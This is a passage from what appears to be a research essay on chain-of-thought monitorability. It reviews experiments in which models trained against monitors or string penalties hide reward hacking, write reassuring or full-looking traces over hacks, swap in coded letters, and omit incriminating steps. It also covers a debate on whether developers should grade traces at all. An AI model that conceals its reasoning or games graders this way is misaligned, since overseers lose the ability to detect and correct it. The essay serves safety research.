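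Monitorability collapsed under the rewards the paper had classed as conflicting and stayed high under the others. One conflicting reward in the coin task was a length penalty, which led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence. The evidence that aligned rewards improve monitorability is weaker. The paper's abstract predicts an improvement but does not list it among the findings, and a model whose traces are already clear has little room to improve.

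The researchers also found that conflicting rewards were hard to optimize. Skaf and colleagues report training times that are consistent with this. Their multiplication model took about 60 minutes of training to get around the shortest list of penalized strings, 80 minutes for a longer list and 110 for the longest. In the coin-flip task, where ordinary English has few substitutes for "heads" and "tails", two of the three final runs had not succeeded after six hours.

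This difficulty may only delay the problem. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the coding model trained against a monitor hacked less during roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write traces that did not reveal the hack, and hacking became common again.

### How well this account fits the cases

The hidden cheating that Baker and colleagues found is the standard example of conflict between the two parts of a reward. The two parts conflict only on tasks where cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt, because an agent that can solve a task honestly can also describe its solution honestly and earn both. The same reward can therefore create a conflict for a weak agent and none for a strong one, and the conflict can disappear as an agent learns. To classify a reward before training, a developer has to know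 what the model will be able to do, as well as how the reward works.

The penalty on specific strings falls somewhere between orthogonal and conflicting. When it covered only the asterisk, the model still described its multiplication in plain words. Each string added to the list left fewer plain descriptions available, and a complete list would have left none. The coin-flip penalty came closer to ruling out every plain description, and the model that got around it used arbitrary letters.

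DeepSeek's language-consistency reward fits the account well. A model can express almost any reasoning in one language, so the reward is orthogonal to a reward for correct answers, and the traces stayed in one language. Training with it still slightly lowered the model's coding accuracy. An orthogonal reward may therefore leave traces readable but make the model slightly worse at its task.

The classification of accidental grading depends on what the graders responded to. Rewarding clear explanations would not create a conflict, but penalizing admissions of misbehavior could. Because the account predicts only the direction of the change, it can't be used to determine whether a grader that saw 1.5% of the attempts had enough influence to matter.

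The information reward fits the account when researchers combine it with the task and monitor rewards, because a model that hides a hack then can't earn all three. On its own, the information reward seems orthogonal because it doesn't discourage open plans to cheat. If so, the account predicts no change in the traces, but degraded traces became more informative. The mismatch is small because the account assumes that traces start out clear.

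The account is weaker for cases where the trace earns no reward of its own. If R_trace is zero, it cannot conflict with the output reward, yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language drifted. The account omits the output reward's effect on the wording of the trace.

In the mathematics and translation tasks of the same information-theory paper, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when models were trained on the task reward alone. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then exploited the flaw in their output. Kaufmann and colleagues could fairly reply that their account covers only reasoning done in the text, and that a model needs no reasoning to put a minus sign in front of a number. But their account would then exclude many of the simple hacks that monitors are supposed to catch.

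The account could cover spillover by treating it as a hidden reward on the trace. If a developer penalizes admissions in the answer and the habit spreads, the effect resembles a direct penalty on admissions in the trace, which conflicts with cheating. This explains why penalizing admissions in the answer can also make them disappear from the trace. But the hidden reward isn't in the reward function, so a developer can't classify it in advance. The documents about monitors fit the account even less well, because they changed the traces without any reward.

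Astra fits the account badly for a different reason. The account concerns whether the text can describe the reasoning, but a model that needs less text may write almost none, even if no reward punishes openness. Astra's abilities might also make conflicting rewards easier to optimize than they were in the experiments. A model that can do the incriminating step without writing it down can leave it out and still complete the task, while a weaker model may have to write it in code or fail.

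### Gaining a role, losing one and never having it

Researchers often say that training degraded a trace when they have only shown that a monitor can't use it. Training may have given the trace a new role or removed an old one, or the trace may never have had the role readers assumed.

Anwar and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, compare a trace to the activations inside a network. They add that a monitor reuses the text for a purpose that played no part in training. This works if the text happens to contain the information the monitor needs in a form it can interpret. On this view, a trace can be useless to a monitor even if nothing has damaged it.

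The search for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer also covered models the researchers had not yet trained. On a set of ethical judgments, only 15% of gpt-oss-20b's traces contained such a passage. On graduate-level science questions, 42% of gpt-oss-120b's traces contained one before the model was trained to shorten them, and 37% did afterward. Someone who tested only the shortened traces might blame the training for the 63% that lacked such a passage, although 58% had lacked one before. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the difference could be chance.

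A trace without such a passage could still influence the answer through many small steps, or record considerations that had already settled it, so the figures are not a count of useless traces. They do show that the moment of decision often cannot be found in the text, even when the trace is under no special pressure.

The case of misspecified rewards also mostly involves roles the trace never had, because monitorability was low throughout that training. The tests that planted hints used models that had already finished training, so they can't show whether the trace lost a role or never had it.

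Hidden cheating is a clearer case of loss, because the penalized agent did not write about its hacks as the baseline agent did. The documents about a monitor had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b. Such a loss doesn't have to be permanent. Yong and colleagues found that just asking for more openness restored much of the monitorability that their training had removed.

When a word disappears from a trace, the model may still do the reasoning that the word supported in several ways. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning "internalized" if the model still uses the extra passes through its layers but the particular words it writes don't matter. They call a trace "vacuous" if it doesn't help with the task at all. In both cases, the text no longer carries information for later steps. In their coin-flip experiment, the text still carried this information, and the new letters also let the model avoid the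 penalty.

The mathematics task in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows how a trace can gain a role after it has stopped revealing misbehavior. The table lists the hacking rates alongside ratings, from 0 to 4, of how complete the traces' reasoning was.

| Reward in the mathematics task | Attempts that hacked | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
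| Task only | 99% | 2.13 |
| Task and monitor | 97% | 3.27 |
| Task, monitor and information | 1% | 3.33 |

Under the task reward alone, most of the hacking was already missing from the traces. Adding the monitor reward hardly changed how often the model hacked, but its traces became much fuller. Almost every attempt was still a hack, so an increase in honest attempts can't explain the change. A full derivation probably kept the monitor from flagging the hack, which would mean the text had taken on the role of a signal to the grader.

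The judge also gave nearly the same completeness rating to traces from a model that hacked 97% of the time and traces from one that hacked 1% of the time. Such a rating cannot replace checking whether the derivation leads to the answer.

### When an effect counts as a role

Hearts pump blood and also make a sound. Both are effects, but hearts evolved because of the pumping. A feature of a trace likewise has a role, in the sense meant here, only if it persists because of what it does for the reward. This takes two comparisons. Let φ be the feature, such as a code word or a reassuring remark:

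$$P_{\text{treated}}(\varphi) > P_{\text{untreated}}(\varphi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[R \mid \varphi\ \text{kept}] > E[R \mid \varphi\ \text{removed}]$$

The comparison of probabilities shows that the training made the feature more common, and the comparison of rewards shows that the feature helps. A feature could meet only the condition on probabilities if it became more common only because it accompanied something else that was useful. It could meet only the condition on rewards if the model had always used it and the training in question made no difference.

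The replaced words come closest to meeting both conditions. The models began to use the substitutes after the penalty started, and inserting a fixed symbol into the coin-flip traces sharply reduced accuracy. During training on the theory-of-mind task, the model's score dipped as it almost completely stopped using characters' names, then recovered as it learned to use substitutes. Its use of real names then settled at an intermediate level, which suggests a balance between the penalty and the usefulness of the names.

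In the hidden-cheating experiment, leaving out the plan meets both conditions. The baseline agent is the untreated comparison, and a trace that admitted to cheating would usually have lost the reward. No published test has removed the reassuring remarks and rerun the monitor, so it is unknown whether they also had a role.

With the flawed writing reward, long lists of topics in the chain of thought helped produce the overlong answers that earned reward. Control models rarely exceeded the word limit, but the lists led even untrained models to exceed it. The sentences about staying within the limit may have had no role, and could have been only a response to the prompt.

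The dependence on the text is built into how the information reward is calculated, and the researchers also compared models trained with and without the reward. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which traces can become more informative. Under "revelation", the model keeps its behavior and exposes it in the trace. Under "replacement", the model switches to another way of reasoning and behaving. The coding model improved mostly by replacement. It began to write correct programs, and its trace became a better record partly because the model misbehaved less.

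Motivated reasoning does not meet the test as it stands. Howe and Carroll introduced the opposing principles only after training, so the model was never rewarded for arguing around them. A more general habit of arguing for the preferred choice may have helped during training and then carried over, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The case of the documents about monitors fails the test more clearly because it involved no reward. Comparison with the control models shows that the documents caused the silence, so the silence is an effect of training, but it doesn't count as a role.

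The evidence on drifting language is incomplete. Blocking English words made one model worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, so some language mixing may help. DeepSeek's comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models tested the effect of a language reward, but not whether the mixing helped the model. Neither kind of comparison exists for o3's vocabulary.

Frontier models rarely have an untreated counterpart. GPT-5.4 Instant had one because OpenAI repeated its training. Sol and Astra differ in pretraining, architecture and probably much else, so Sol is not an untreated version of Astra. Comparing them shows that Astra's traces reveal less, but not that revealing less ever helped Astra earn reward.

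### Whether to forbid all pressure on the trace

If only conflicting rewards cause harm, a complete ban on grading traces also rules out some useful, harmless training. Several people quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* disagree about whether developers can safely grade traces when the rewards don't conflict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train only on the final output, and never on anything they use to learn how the model reached it.

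Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behavior. He is mainly defending research on training with activations. He accepts that grading traces turned out very different from grading outputs, but points out that this was not obvious in advance. He thinks researchers should find out which methods cause harm before ruling any out.

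Bronson Schoen argues that developers need a detector they have not trained on. If they train on outputs, they can still look for problems in the traces. If they also train on traces, they have to rely on activations, and if they train on those too, they may have no detector left. Nanda thinks this assumes that all methods for reading activations would fail together, when one may keep working after another has failed.

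The post itself favors using some measures for training and keeping others for evaluation. It describes an argument by Matt MacDermott for why the two uses differ so much. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

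$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5$$

If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model will pass and the chance will stay at about 10%. Discarding models that fail helps only if the developer doesn't keep revising the ideas until something passes, because many rounds of revision would also select for models that get around the test, though more slowly.

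Schoen also objects that laboratories assume a useful method is harmless until someone shows that it causes obfuscation. His example is deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model on example traces that reason about its safety rules. He says OpenAI uses the method without having shown that it avoids obfuscation. The post says this kind of training is probably beneficial because the examples pair sound reasoning with matching answers, but it admits that its arguments are vague.

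Schoen seems right that the developer should supply the evidence. The developer controls the training and can compare models with and without a proposed reward, while outsiders usually see only the finished model. The account by Kaufmann and colleagues can help a developer choose which rewards to test, but it is not reliable enough to replace the test. A reward that looks orthogonal may conflict with another reward that the developer has misunderstood, or that reinforces a hack nobody has noticed.

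A ban is also easier to enforce, because OpenAI's detection system can search for graders that receive traces without having to judge what those graders reward. But a ban does not address spillover, training documents or models' greater capability without a chain of thought, so a developer who follows it still has to measure monitorability.

Exceptions are easiest to defend for rewards that concern only the form of a trace, such as its language. DeepSeek trained one model with its language-consistency reward and one without, then checked whether the traces stayed in one language and whether the answers were still correct. This came close to the right test, which would have checked whether a monitor could detect misbehavior equally well in both models.
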